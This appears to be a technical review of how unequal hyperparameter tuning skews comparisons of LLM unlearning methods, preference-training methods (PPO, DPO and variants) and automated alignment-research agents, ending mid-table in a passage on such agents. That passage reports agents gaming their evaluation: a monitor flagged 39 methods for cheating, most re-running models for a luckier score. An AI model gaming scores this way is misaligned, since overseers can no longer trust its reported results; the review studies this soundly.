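The first term pushes the activations on forget text, h_f, toward a fixed random direction u with length c. The second term keeps the activations on retain text, h_r, near their original values h_r⁰. A higher α favours retention, while c and the choice of layer determine how much the first term disrupts the model. The right c probably depends on the size of a model's activations. *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) ended up with 4.39 for a Llama model, and *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used 1,200 for Gemma 4. Someone who copied either value to the other model would probably get a poor result and might blame the method.

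Learning rates don't carry over between methods either. On RWKU, Yüce and colleagues chose a learning rate for NPO that was 22 times the one they chose for GradDiff. Using the same number of steps and the same learning rate for every method, as Seth and colleagues did for fine-tuning defences, would leave at least one of these two methods poorly tuned.

### Baselines with fixed settings

Jin and colleagues propose REX for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks ("experts") and use only a few for each token. REX adds new experts, trains the model to concentrate hazardous knowledge in them, deletes them, and then cleans up what is left with a light round of RMU. The main text describes a hyperparameter search for each of the nine baselines, but the settings listed in the appendix are mostly shared, with a weight of 1 on the forgetting term and 1 or 0 on the retain term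 for most methods. REX's settings vary more across the six combinations of model and subject.

GradDiff shows what can happen with fixed settings. It had α = γ = 1 in all of these runs:

| Model and subject | Learning rate | WMDP accuracy, before and after | School mathematics, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 0.000001 | 83.2% / 81.0% | 85.8% / 74.7% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 0.000001 | 78.9% / 28.6% | 71.4% / 40.5% |
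| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 0.000005 | 57.6% / 36.9% | 85.8% / 0.0% |

At the same learning rate, GradDiff removed almost nothing from one model and almost everything from another. Yüce and colleagues, searching on other models and data, settled on an α/γ of about 7, so a ratio of 1 may have been too low.

Two newer losses, WGA and SatImp, give less weight to tokens that the model has already forgotten. Jin and colleagues ran both without a retain term because, they explained, this was the form that forgot effectively in their setting. Both collapsed in five of the six combinations. Yüce and colleagues ran both with a retain term, and the model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, stayed within about a point of the original with either loss.

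RMU may also have been under-tuned as a baseline. On biology, REX beat it by 11.6 points for Qwen3.5 and 7.8 for Intern-S2, but for both models REX's RMU clean-up used ten times the baseline's learning rate. For Gemma 4 the two rates were equal, and the baseline removed more knowledge than REX did. But the learning rate can't explain the whole lead, because Jin and colleagues also applied REX's exact clean-up to the original models, and this left more hazardous knowledge than REX did in every setting.

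The main claim for REX is that its removal of knowledge lasts through ordinary further training. After the same instruction fine-tuning, Qwen3.5 scored 42.8% on the biology questions with REX and 78.3% with RMU. REX ended with the lowest score in all six settings. On biology, it led the best baseline by 20 to 33 points, and better tuning of the baselines seems unlikely to close gaps that large. For Gemma 4 on cybersecurity, though, the lead was only 1.5 points.

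Another sign of poor settings is a baseline that fails on an easier task but works on a harder one. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports utility for GradDiff of 0.67, 0.00 and 0.56 after forgetting 1%, 5% and 10% of TOFU. At 10%, GradDiff's average of utility and forgetting was 0.747, second only to the proposed method's 0.770. At 5%, GradDiff averaged 0.439 and the proposed method 0.722. It would be strange if forgetting 5% always removed all utility when forgetting 10% does not, so most of the larger lead at 5% may come from one bad run or setting.

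### Tuned on one score and ranked on another

Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods on the 10% TOFU task with a Llama model of 1 billion parameters. They allotted 27 trials to each method, although the grids they list contain between 20 and 27 combinations. They chose the settings with the best harmonic mean of forgetting and utility. (A harmonic mean is low if any one of its parts is low.)

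The final ranking added a third score, privacy, which measures how closely the unlearned model resembles one that never saw the forget set. Dorna and colleagues left it out of the tuning because a developer who already had such a model wouldn't need unlearning. The table shows the four main methods and IdkDPO, which trains the model to prefer "I don't know". The tuning score in the last row uses the same formula.

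| | Forgetting | Utility | Privacy | Tuning score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.003 | 0.87 | 0.009 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Never trained on the forget set | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.58 |

SimNPO came first in the final ranking and GradDiff last. But the model that never saw the forget set, which unlearning tries to reproduce, gets a tuning score of only 0.47, and six of the eight methods score higher. Maximizing the tuning score therefore pushes a method past that goal, making it worse at predicting the forgotten answers than a model that never learned them. SimNPO was only sixth on the tuning score, and a more thorough search might have raised that score and moved SimNPO out of first place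 in the final ranking.

The final ranking partly supports the original claims. NPO's inventors designed it to avoid the collapse of gradient-based losses, and SimNPO modifies NPO. Dorna and colleagues' final score ranks SimNPO above NPO and NPO above GradDiff, while the tuning score reverses that order. RMU, introduced for WMDP, came a close second on a task it wasn't designed for. Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking depends on the scoring procedure and that the field has no standard for choosing models. They also suggest detecting when a model is back in its "default" state and stopping there. A tuner could similarly set a target level of forgetting instead of always rewarding more.

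### A separate search for every method

Yüce and colleagues argue that baselines often look worse than they are because their tuning budgets are small. Their method, ATWU (alternating token-weighted unlearning), learns which tokens in the forget set contain the knowledge to remove. For example, in an answer that names an author, the name should get a high weight and the words around it a low one.

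Their tuning has two stages. On TOFU, each method first gets 50 trials of Bayesian optimization on the 10% task with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, starting with the settings its inventors recommend. Bayesian optimization is a reasonable choice over CMA-ES with so few trials. The second stage moves the best settings to an 8-billion-parameter model and retunes only the learning rate, with five trials. On RWKU, the first stage has 20 short trials with a fixed learning rate, and the second has five full-length trials to choose the learning rate. Every method gets the same number of trials, but on TOFU, GradDiff has three numerical settings to tune while RMU and ATWU each have five, so GradDiff's search covers its settings more densely.

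The final evaluation asks each question in several wordings, and a judge model checks the answers for the forgotten content. Forget quality is the percentage by which unlearning lowers the worst-case judge score on the forget set. Retain degradation is the percentage lost on the retain set. Unlearning quality is forget quality minus retain degradation, or zero if that is negative. One pass costs about $180 in judge fees, too much to repeat for every trial.

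The search therefore maximizes a substitute score that takes little compute. On TOFU, this score is the average extraction strength on the retain set minus the average on the forget set. Extraction strength is 1 − k/T for an answer of T tokens, where k is the number of opening tokens the model must be given before it completes the rest word for word. If it must be given the first three tokens of a ten-token answer, the extraction strength is 0.7. On RWKU, Yüce and colleagues use a similar difference based on word overlap.

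The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model on the 10% TOFU task, with RWKU in the last column. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the model to prefer an alternative answer to the original one. JensUn replaces the usual losses with a bounded measure of distance between probability distributions.

| Method | Substitute score | Forget quality | Retain degradation | Unlearning quality | Unlearning quality, RWKU |
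|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATWU | 0.940 | 95.2 | 3.5 | 91.7 | 58.7 |
| JensUn | 0.910 | 98.0 | 9.6 | 88.3 | 49.3 |
| RMU | 0.956 | 87.2 | 1.3 | 85.9 | not tested |
| SatImp | 0.917 | 78.6 | 3.0 | 75.6 | 48.0 |
| SimNPO | 0.828 | 69.3 | 6.5 | 62.8 | 22.1 |
| WGA | 0.924 | 66.8 | 4.8 | 62.1 | 51.9 |
| DPO | 0.547 | 59.5 | 15.0 | 44.5 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 0.798 | 48.0 | 5.0 | 43.0 | 8.5 |
| GradDiff | 0.742 | 39.7 | 17.3 | 22.4 | 45.2 |

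RMU is the clearest case of an older baseline catching up. The paper that introduced WGA had placed it behind several preference-based methods on TOFU. After tuning, it scored twice as high as NPO and beat WGA by 24 points. Yüce and colleagues explain that earlier comparisons had tuned the loss weights but not the learning rate, the layer or c. (They don't report an untuned RMU run on the same measure, so it isn't possible to calculate a recovered share.)

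RMU might have done even better with wider search ranges. The search chose layer 4, the lowest allowed, and a first-stage learning rate of 0.0000488, just under the maximum of 0.00005. The second-stage learning rate was also close to the maximum. ATWU's 5.8-point lead over RMU is therefore uncertain, especially since each final result comes from a single run.

GradDiff stayed last on this TOFU task, but on RWKU it beat two newer methods, NPO by 37 points and SimNPO by 23.

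### Settings tuned on one task and reused on others

Yüce and colleagues tuned on the 10% TOFU task and reused the settings for the two smaller ones, with mixed results. On the 1% task, DPO's unlearning quality on the small model was 72.2, compared with 29.5 for ATWU. On the larger model, DPO led by 70.6 to 50.0, but the quality of its general answers fell. Each of the 40 questions in this forget set counts for about 2.5 points, much less than DPO's leads.

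They attribute ATWU's result to the small forget set, which gives it few examples to learn the token weights from. The reused settings are another possible cause. JensUn scored 0.0, 88.3 and 88.3 on the larger model when forgetting 1%, 5% and 10%, and 29.8, 2.7 and 82.8 on the smaller one. These jumps suggest that JensUn's settings needed retuning for each task, as Melis and colleagues found when they moved language models between text collections.

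### Whether the cheap score favours a method

Across the nine methods in the table, the rank correlation between the substitute score and unlearning quality on TOFU is 0.75, so the substitute is informative, but it can still mislead a search. A model that repeats an answer correctly except for the last token gets an extraction strength of zero, as if it had forgotten everything. On the small model, a method called FUNDIAL had almost the same substitute score as ATWU (0.712 against 0.717) but less than half the unlearning quality (35.4 against 78.1). The substitute score therefore did little to steer FUNDIAL's search toward settings that forget more thoroughly.

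The substitute also seems to have a floor. On the larger model, JensUn, ATWU and RMU all reached an extraction strength of 0.033 on the forget set, although their worst-case judge scores were 2.0, 4.8 and 12.8 out of 100. Once a method reaches that floor, the search can only gain by improving retention. RMU had the lowest retain degradation of all the methods, and a search that used the judge might have traded some retention for better forgetting.

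JensUn may have done poorly because the substitute doesn't measure general writing quality. When a judge compared its answers to ordinary requests with those of the original model, JensUn's win rate was only 11%, where 50% would mean equal quality. On RWKU, with different settings, its win rate was 46.5%. A search that rejected models with poor writing might have found a usable version of JensUn for TOFU too.

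ATWU had an advantage that doesn't appear in the trial counts. Yüce and colleagues used the judge to score 14 variants of it, varying its regularization and how often it updates the token weights. They present these as ablations, or tests of what each part contributes, but the results could also have guided the design. The ablations used an earlier version of ATWU, which scored 66.6 for unlearning quality on the small model, compared with 78.1 for the final version. ATWU's TOFU settings are also round numbers (0.5, 3, 7 and 0.05), unlike those of the baselines, which suggests someone chose or adjusted them by hand.

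Some of ATWU's lead over earlier token-weighting methods comes from its loss rather than its choice of tokens. Given correct labels for which tokens to forget, the small model reached an unlearning quality of only 39.5 with plain gradient ascent plus a retain term, but 86.2 with a loss that weakens as tokens become unlikely. Most of the earlier methods used plain gradient ascent, so they might improve a lot with the better loss.

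When tuning a method, it matters more that the substitute score and the judge score agree on its best trial than that they correlate across methods. Yüce and colleagues report judge scores only for the selected settings of each baseline. They rejected the trial with the best substitute score once, for SatImp on RWKU, because the model hadn't forgotten enough. It would be fairer to run the full evaluation on the top three or five trials of every method, using separate validation questions, and select the trial with the best judge score.

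## Preference training: PPO, DPO and its variants

Many chat models first learn to refuse harmful requests through preference training. The data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, labelled to show which answer people or a judge model preferred. In safety data, that is usually the safer one. Researchers have published dozens of methods for learning from such pairs and reported that most of them beat an older one. Several groups have since compared the methods again with more even tuning, though mostly on general helpfulness, mathematics or code.

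### Two ways to learn from pairs

The older approach starts by training a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. Its loss for one pair is −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w and r_l are the scores of the preferred and the rejected answer and σ is the logistic function. PPO then trains the language model on its own answers to maximize, on average,

r − β log(p/p⁰)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to an answer, and p⁰ is the probability the starting model assigned to it. The setting β controls how strongly PPO keeps the model near its starting point.

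DPO needs no reward model. The model that maximizes the expression above gives each answer a probability proportional to p⁰ exp(r/β). Solving for r gives β log(p/p⁰) plus a constant that is the same for all answers to a prompt. The constant cancels in r_w − r_l, so the reward model's loss becomes a loss on the language model itself:

L = −log σ(β h), where h = log(p_w/p_w⁰) − log(p_l/p_l⁰)

The quantity h measures how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Each pair's gradient is scaled by the factor 1 − σ(βh), which starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.27 when βh reaches 1. With β at 0.1, this happens at h = 10, which for 200-token answers is an average gain in relative probability of about 5% per token. With β at 0.01, the gain has to be about 65% per token. A smaller β therefore lets the model move further before this factor falls.

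*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) introduced DPO and reported that it matched or beat PPO-based methods "with virtually no tuning of hyperparameters". PPO has many more settings than DPO, so a PPO baseline is easy to under-tune.

### PPO after tuning

By 2024, DPO had many of the best academic results, while the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude used PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, looked for the reason in how academics ran PPO. They added three changes one after another:

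- **Advantage normalization.** PPO learns from the advantage, which is how much better an answer scored than expected. Normalization puts the advantages in each batch on a common scale.
- **A larger batch.** The baseline used 64 answers per batch, and the default for the main experiments was 512.
- **A moving reference.** The model that defines p⁰ slowly follows the model in training, so the penalty holds it back less.

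The table shows results on HH-RLHF, a set of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, and on APPS, a set of programming problems. Iterated DPO repeats DPO on new answers from the model.

| | HH-RLHF, average reward | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% |
| Iterated DPO | 0.678 | 34.2% | 3.7% |
| PPO, baseline | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% |
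| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% |
| + larger batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| + moving reference | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% |

Better settings reversed the ranking on code, where baseline PPO did worse than no preference training. On dialogue, PPO was already ahead before the three changes, and they added little.

Xu and colleagues tuned DPO less, searching only over batch sizes while keeping β at 0.1 and the learning rate at 0.000001. In a side test, β values of 0.05 and 0.2 made little difference, but later work found that some models did best with values 10 to 30 times smaller than 0.1. On a harder set of programming contests, the DPO model solved no problems, although the supervised model had solved 15.2%. Xu and colleagues count this against DPO, but such a complete failure may also be a sign of a bad setting, and a run with a lower learning rate would have helped check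 this.

They also give a theoretical reason for DPO's weakness. Suppose the starting model gives answers A and B half the time each and never gives C, and the only preference pair in the data ranks A above B. DPO's loss reaches its minimum whenever B has probability zero, even if the trained model gives C 90% of the time. PPO prevents this because its penalty is infinite for any answer the starting model never gives.

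### The same comparison on safety data

Xu and colleagues also ran a safety comparison on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model trained on Alpaca. Separate evaluation models scored the answers, and the helpfulness score is relative to Beaver, a model the SafeRLHF team released.

| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
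|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO, after supervised training on safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterated DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| PPO, after supervised training on safe answers | 99.6% | +4.47 |

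With DPO as the baseline and PPO as the proposed method, the three changes to DPO's data give a recovered share of 0.92 for safety but only 0.23 for helpfulness. The first two changes alone give 0.58 for safety and 1.13 for helpfulness. No version of DPO matched PPO on both scores.

All of these improvements came from the choice of training data. A search over β and the learning rate, with CMA-ES or any other tuner, would have missed them unless the search space included the data filters. PPO was also sensitive to the filters. Without either kind of same-label pair, its helpfulness fell to −8.04 because the model often declined to answer.

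Other studies found smaller gaps between the two methods. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Ivison and colleagues trained both on the same data. PPO scored 2.3 points higher on safety, 2.9 higher on coding and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) found the opposite order for safety. On one set of prompts unlike the training data, DPO scored about 0.91 for safety and PPO about 0.86. KTO, a variant that learns from single answers labelled good or bad, scored about 0.79. PPO's large safety lead over plain DPO in Xu's experiment therefore probably depended heavily on the data and the starting model.

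### Eight variants with a search for each

The most careful comparison of DPO with its successors comes from Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They tested eight methods that learn directly from fixed pairs. Four are pairwise, which means that the loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the two answers:

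- **DPO** uses the loss above.
- **IPO** replaces the logistic function with a squared error that pulls h toward a fixed target, 1/(2β).
- **SimPO** drops the starting model. It scores an answer by its average log probability per token and asks for a margin γ between the two.
- **ORPO** scores an answer by its odds, p/(1 − p).

The other four, APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT, are pointwise. They raise the preferred answer's score and lower the rejected answer's score separately, regardless of the gap between the two scores.

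ORPO and ASFT originally combined preference training with supervised training in a single stage. Gorbatovski and colleagues moved the supervised part into a separate stage, which the other methods already had. They tested the change on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers with those of a reference model. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, ORPO's length-corrected win rate rose from 14.8% to 24.1%, while DPO scored 23.4%. With ORPO as the baseline and DPO as the rival, the recovered share is 1.08 on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.76 on ArenaHard, a similar test with harder prompts. ASFT gained much less, rising from 14.5% to 16.4% on AlpacaEval 2. Using 5–10% of the data in the supervised stage was enough to reach at least 95% of the full score.

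ORPO and ASFT also had no β, which amounts to fixing it at 1. Searching over β added another 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. ASFT gained 43.4 points on summarizing Reddit posts.

The main comparison used a grid of at least six β values and up to four learning rates. The number of runs below is calculated from the published grids.

| Method | Type | Runs, 8B | Best β, 8B | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | ArenaHard, 8B |
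|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 18 | 0.003 | 11.4% | 26.8% | 19.0% |
| IPO | pairwise | 18 | 0.001 | 11.2% | 28.2% | 19.1% |
| SimPO | pairwise | 7 | 1.0 | 10.6% | 27.7% | 21.5% |
| ORPO | pairwise | 24 | 0.5 | 10.7% | 28.3% | 20.9% |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 28 | 0.003 | 10.4% | 23.2% | 17.3% |
| NCA | pointwise | 36 | 0.0003 | 10.3% | 23.2% | 15.1% |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 24 | 0.0003 | 10.6% | 23.2% | 15.2% |
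| ASFT | pointwise | 24 | 0.1 | 10.6% | 20.8% | 13.5% |

The best β for the larger model varied by a factor of more than 3,000 between methods, so a shared value would have made several of them perform much worse. The best β for DPO also depended on the task and the model. It was 0.05 for the Reddit summaries, between 0.003 and 0.01 for general instructions, and 0.05 or 0.1 for mathematics.

### What was left after tuning

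The pairwise methods are too close to rank. ORPO has the highest AlpacaEval score on the larger model, but its three best settings average 25.7%, compared with 26.2% for DPO's best three, so ORPO ranks first because of one good run. These scores also come from the benchmark used to choose the settings, so luck in that selection inflates each of them somewhat.

The gap between the pairwise and pointwise methods is better supported. It appears on every test of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and again on Mistral 7B, and it remains when the comparison uses each method's best three settings instead of its single best. The unequal budgets can't explain it, because the pointwise methods had at least as many runs as the pairwise ones. The search range could explain part of it, since three of the four pointwise methods did best at the lowest learning rate tested and might have done better at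 an even lower one. But on Mistral, all four pairwise methods also did best at the lowest rate tested, and they still outperformed the pointwise ones.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also put the score from a newer method, AlphaPO, into both a pairwise and a pointwise loss, so that only the type of loss differed. On mathematics with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the pairwise version averaged 31.6% and the pointwise version 29.2%. With 7 billion parameters, the two were nearly equal.

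Their explanation is that a pointwise loss keeps adjusting the model on pairs it already ranks correctly, which uses up capacity it needs for harder ones. This would matter most on tasks of medium difficulty. On the easy Reddit task, seven of the eight methods won at least 90% of comparisons, and a pointwise method came first. In the 3-billion-parameter experiment, where the task was hard for the model, AlpacaEval scores differed by only about one point.

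### Twenty variants without a search

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO with 19 variants on school mathematics, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and five seeds each. None of the variants was significantly better than plain DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points.

Li used default settings and tuned none of the methods, so this result is weaker support than it looks for the claim that the variants hardly differ. SimPO had β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, so the preferred answer reaches the loss's margin only when its average log probability per token is γ/β = 5 higher than the rejected answer's, which makes its tokens about 150 times as likely. Gorbatovski and colleagues used a ratio of 0.5 in their main experiments, which makes the tokens about 1.6 times as likely. Their best β for SimPO on mathematics was 20, which is 200 times Li's. SimPO's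 last place may therefore be due more to its settings than to the method, although the same settings gave the best score of all on a model with 7 billion parameters (85.8%, against 83.9% for DPO).

The test could also have missed real gains. ORPO beat DPO by 4.1 points on average, but with five seeds and a significance threshold corrected for 19 comparisons, the test would usually miss a true gain of that size.

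SimPO scored close to DPO when others tuned it properly. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tried 32 combinations of data size, learning rate, β and γ for SimPO, and the best averaged 62.4 over eleven tests, one point below DPO.

Li found a larger difference between learning from fixed pairs and learning from fresh answers. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a version of GRPO, which learns from fresh answers, scored 58.0%, 8.9 points above DPO. This agrees with the gain from iterated DPO on SafeRLHF. But on a harder mathematics test, the same GRPO model was only 0.1 points ahead of DPO.

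### Ease of tuning as a merit

In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) object to the common practice of comparing the best run of a new method with a baseline at fixed settings. They also think that comparing both methods at their best settings misses what most users need, because a developer who can do only three runs may have a good reason to prefer one method even if the two tie at their best.

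One study compared DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, a length-normalized version of DPO, by training Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on SafeRLHF with each method. It tested the resulting models on HH-RLHF prompts, with a reward model as the judge. At their best settings, the three methods had average rewards of about 1.6, within 0.05 points of each other. SimPO's answers beat DPO's 51.1% of the time and lost 47.5% of the time.

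Ahrabian and colleagues then compared the runs at the 75th percentile of each grid, which is about where the best of three random trials falls on average. DPO now won only 44.3% of its comparisons with SimPO. Many of the DPO runs had failed to learn anything beyond the supervised model.

However, the result depends heavily on the ranges. DPO's β ran from 0.01 to 0.5, a factor of 50, while SimPO's ran only from 1.0 to 2.5, which makes SimPO look easier to tune. Gorbatovski and colleagues varied SimPO's β by a factor of 100 and found that methods with a reference model, such as DPO, were generally more stable. It is therefore unclear which of the two is easier to tune.

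Some newer methods are designed to remove the problem. *ξ-DPO* (2026) computes its single setting from a quantile of the training data instead of searching for it. Others add settings. According to *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026), α-DPO blends SimPO (α = 0) with DPO (α = 1) to try to reduce sensitivity to β and γ. By the inclusion argument for optimizers, α-DPO should match the better of the two after a good search, but the search has one more dimension.

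Testing whether a method needs little tuning requires a different experiment from testing whether it is better. Each method should be run with its inventors' recommended settings on several models and datasets, or with budgets of one, three and five trials from hyperparameter ranges fixed in advance. Li's experiment comes close to the first design, but with only one model and one task. Its SimPO settings are doubtful, but otherwise it gives little reason to switch from plain DPO.

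Papers that propose new variants don't always separate the two claims. *SimPO* (2024) calls tuning crucial and reports a separate learning rate search for each method. *Pre-DPO* (2025) tested seven values of β for its DPO baseline, then four learning rates for the two best values. But *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) lists three values of β for DPO and 15 combinations of β and an extra setting for its normalized version.

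### From helpfulness to safety

Neither Gorbatovski and colleagues nor Li tested safety, and a tie on helpfulness may not mean a tie on safety. In Xu's experiment, iterated DPO and PPO were level on safety but far apart on helpfulness, so two methods could also tie on helpfulness and differ on safety. Ahrabian and colleagues trained on safety data, but they scored the answers for general quality and did not measure the rate of harmful responses.

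In safety pairs, the refusal and the harmful answer usually diverge in the first few words, whereas two helpful answers can differ anywhere. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) attributes the success of POET, which truncates the longer answer in each pair to the length of the shorter one, to this difference. With SafeRLHF training data, adding POET to plain DPO raised the share of safe answers on AdvBench from 45.2% to 82.1% for a Mistral model and from 78.3% to 87.3% for a Llama 3 model.

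Those gains are much larger than any difference among the tuned pairwise methods on helpfulness, so POET may have a real advantage on safety data. But Xu and colleagues raised DPO's safety rate by 40 points with an extra supervised stage and two data filters. Comparing POET with a DPO baseline that has the same improvements and its own search over β and the learning rate would show how much of POET's lead remains.

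## Automated alignment researchers: many attempts against one

AI agents now propose safety training methods too, and a small team of agents can try more than a hundred in two days. When a paper compares the best of these with methods from human researchers, the two sides may have put different amounts of effort into searching over ideas and training data, as well as hyperparameters.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner made the largest such comparison in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic whose revised version is called *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The agents' best methods beat the human ideas every time, but the agents found them through long searches, while each human idea got one attempt.

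### Five agents and 48 hours

The study covers ten alignment failures, such as deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel to improve one open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

Each of the five agents read a shared survey of the literature, chose a method and wrote it up before training. A monitoring model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using benchmark questions or a stronger model's answers as training data. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the result, and the agent posted it where the other four could read it and reuse the code. The search ended after 48 hours or when scores stopped improving.

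Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had closed:

gap closed = (trained model − untrained model) / (1 − untrained model)

The agents maximized the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 90%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 60%, but the geometric mean (the cube root of the product) is 42%. If any benchmark fails to improve, the overall score is zero.

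A capability check tested general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following. It rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's. Because each test had only 200 or 300 questions, Chen and colleagues calculate that a score had to drop by more than roughly 11 to 13 points for the method to be rejected. Instruction-following fell in all ten reported models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and none of these drops triggered a rejection. The original abstract says the methods preserve general capability, which the revised abstract weakens to "largely preserving".

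### One attempt per human idea

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical safety research wrote 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea as written and ran the training with three seeds. The people who wrote the ideas could not revise them after seeing a score.

| Failure | Methods the agents tried | Best agent method | Human ideas | Best human idea |
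|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 44 | 96% | 5 | 0% |
| Deception | 163 | 82% | 6 | 68% |
| Prompt injection | 151 | 79% | 3 | 15% |
| Jailbreaks | 152 | 67% | 7 | 10% |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% | 4 | 0% |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% | 1 | 23% |
| Sycophancy | 221 | 26% | 4 | 12% |

(The human figures are the highest that the study's charts show. At least one of them, for power seeking, belongs to an idea that failed the capability check.)

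Anthropic's summary of the study reports a much larger difference for deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%. The 85% is the average of the agents' best methods over several runs, but the 20% is the average of all six human ideas. The best human idea closed 68%. If the average human idea is the default baseline, picking the best of the six gives a recovered share of 0.74 without any tuning.

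The human average is so low probably because most of the six ideas scored zero. Two ideas closed 68% and 51% of the gap, so the average would be 20% if the other four closed none of it. Under the geometric mean and the capability check, one weak benchmark result or one damaged ability can reduce a method's score to zero. An agent whose method scored zero could look for the cause and try again, but each human idea had only one attempt.

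Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't iterate. They add that the agents' figure is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

The benchmarks average about 200 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, which is 7% of the remaining gap. Averaging over three benchmarks reduces this to about 4%. By this rough estimate, the bias would make the luckiest of 150 equally good methods appear to close about ten points more of the gap than it really does. Differences between training seeds would increase the bias, but the many clearly worse methods in a real search would reduce it. Luck could therefore explain a good part of the 14-point leads on deception and sycophancy, but not the 57-point lead on jailbreaks.

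The humans had fewer attempts, but they didn't cost less. Chen and colleagues paid them $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 per idea. An agent costs about $4 an hour, so five agents cost about $960 for 48 hours, plus the GPU time for training and scoring. For the same money, a developer could have one human idea or a complete agent search. That is a good reason to use agents, but it doesn't show that their methods are better than a human idea developed just as thoroughly.

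### Runs that started from a human idea

In the closest thing to an equal-effort test, the agents started from one human idea each in 30 new runs and chose their own direction in another 30 runs on the same failures. Both groups could iterate, and they did about equally well.

Starting from a human idea was therefore not a disadvantage once the agents could work on it, which makes it more likely that the human ideas lost the first comparison partly for lack of iteration. But the agents had instructions to implement the human idea faithfully and then build on it, and they could abandon it if something else clearly worked better after a fair try, so a run could end with a method unrelated to the idea it started from.

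A further experiment on jailbreaks suggests that the starting idea often stopped mattering. Chen and colleagues ran 21 teams of five agents. Seven teams got no human idea, seven got one shared idea, and seven got a different idea for each agent. They sorted the proposed methods into eight families. The teams with a different idea for each agent covered more families at first, but this difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half, all three kinds of team were working mostly within a single family. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, by less than the margin of error.

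Agents also did all the iterating in both groups, so the experiment can't show how well human researchers would have done with 150 attempts.

A stricter test would keep the human method and tune only its settings. This matters for the deception ideas, for example, because the best human idea and the best agent method are closely related. Both train the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as without it, and both take the target answers from the model itself. The human author suggested a LoRA rank of 16, a learning rate of about 0.0001 and two passes over about 1,000 examples, and called these ["starting values to tune"]. The agents' best method used a rank of 8, half the learning rate and one pass over 2,000 to 2,600 examples. It also added pairs of examples that differ only in whether a planted statement is true.

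The 14-point gap could come from the new examples, the settings or luck. Running CMA-ES or another tuner on the human recipe for 150 trials would help separate these causes, but Chen and colleagues report no such search.

### Repeats and variations

Many of the agents' attempts were close variations on one method. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique from earlier research. For power seeking, 95% used preference training, mostly DPO. The agents varied the data, the loss and the settings around these methods, so much of their work was tuning in a broad sense.

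A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and 26 of those re-ran the same model in the hope of a luckier score. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One such re-run reached the top three for its failure, though none became a reported result. Excluding exact repeats only partly solves the problem, because an agent that makes 20 trivial changes to a method and keeps the best result benefits from nearly the same luck without breaking a rule.

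More attempts don't help much if the search excludes the methods that work. Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy search with restrictions on what the agents could try, and each search proposed at least 150 methods:

| What the agents could use | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
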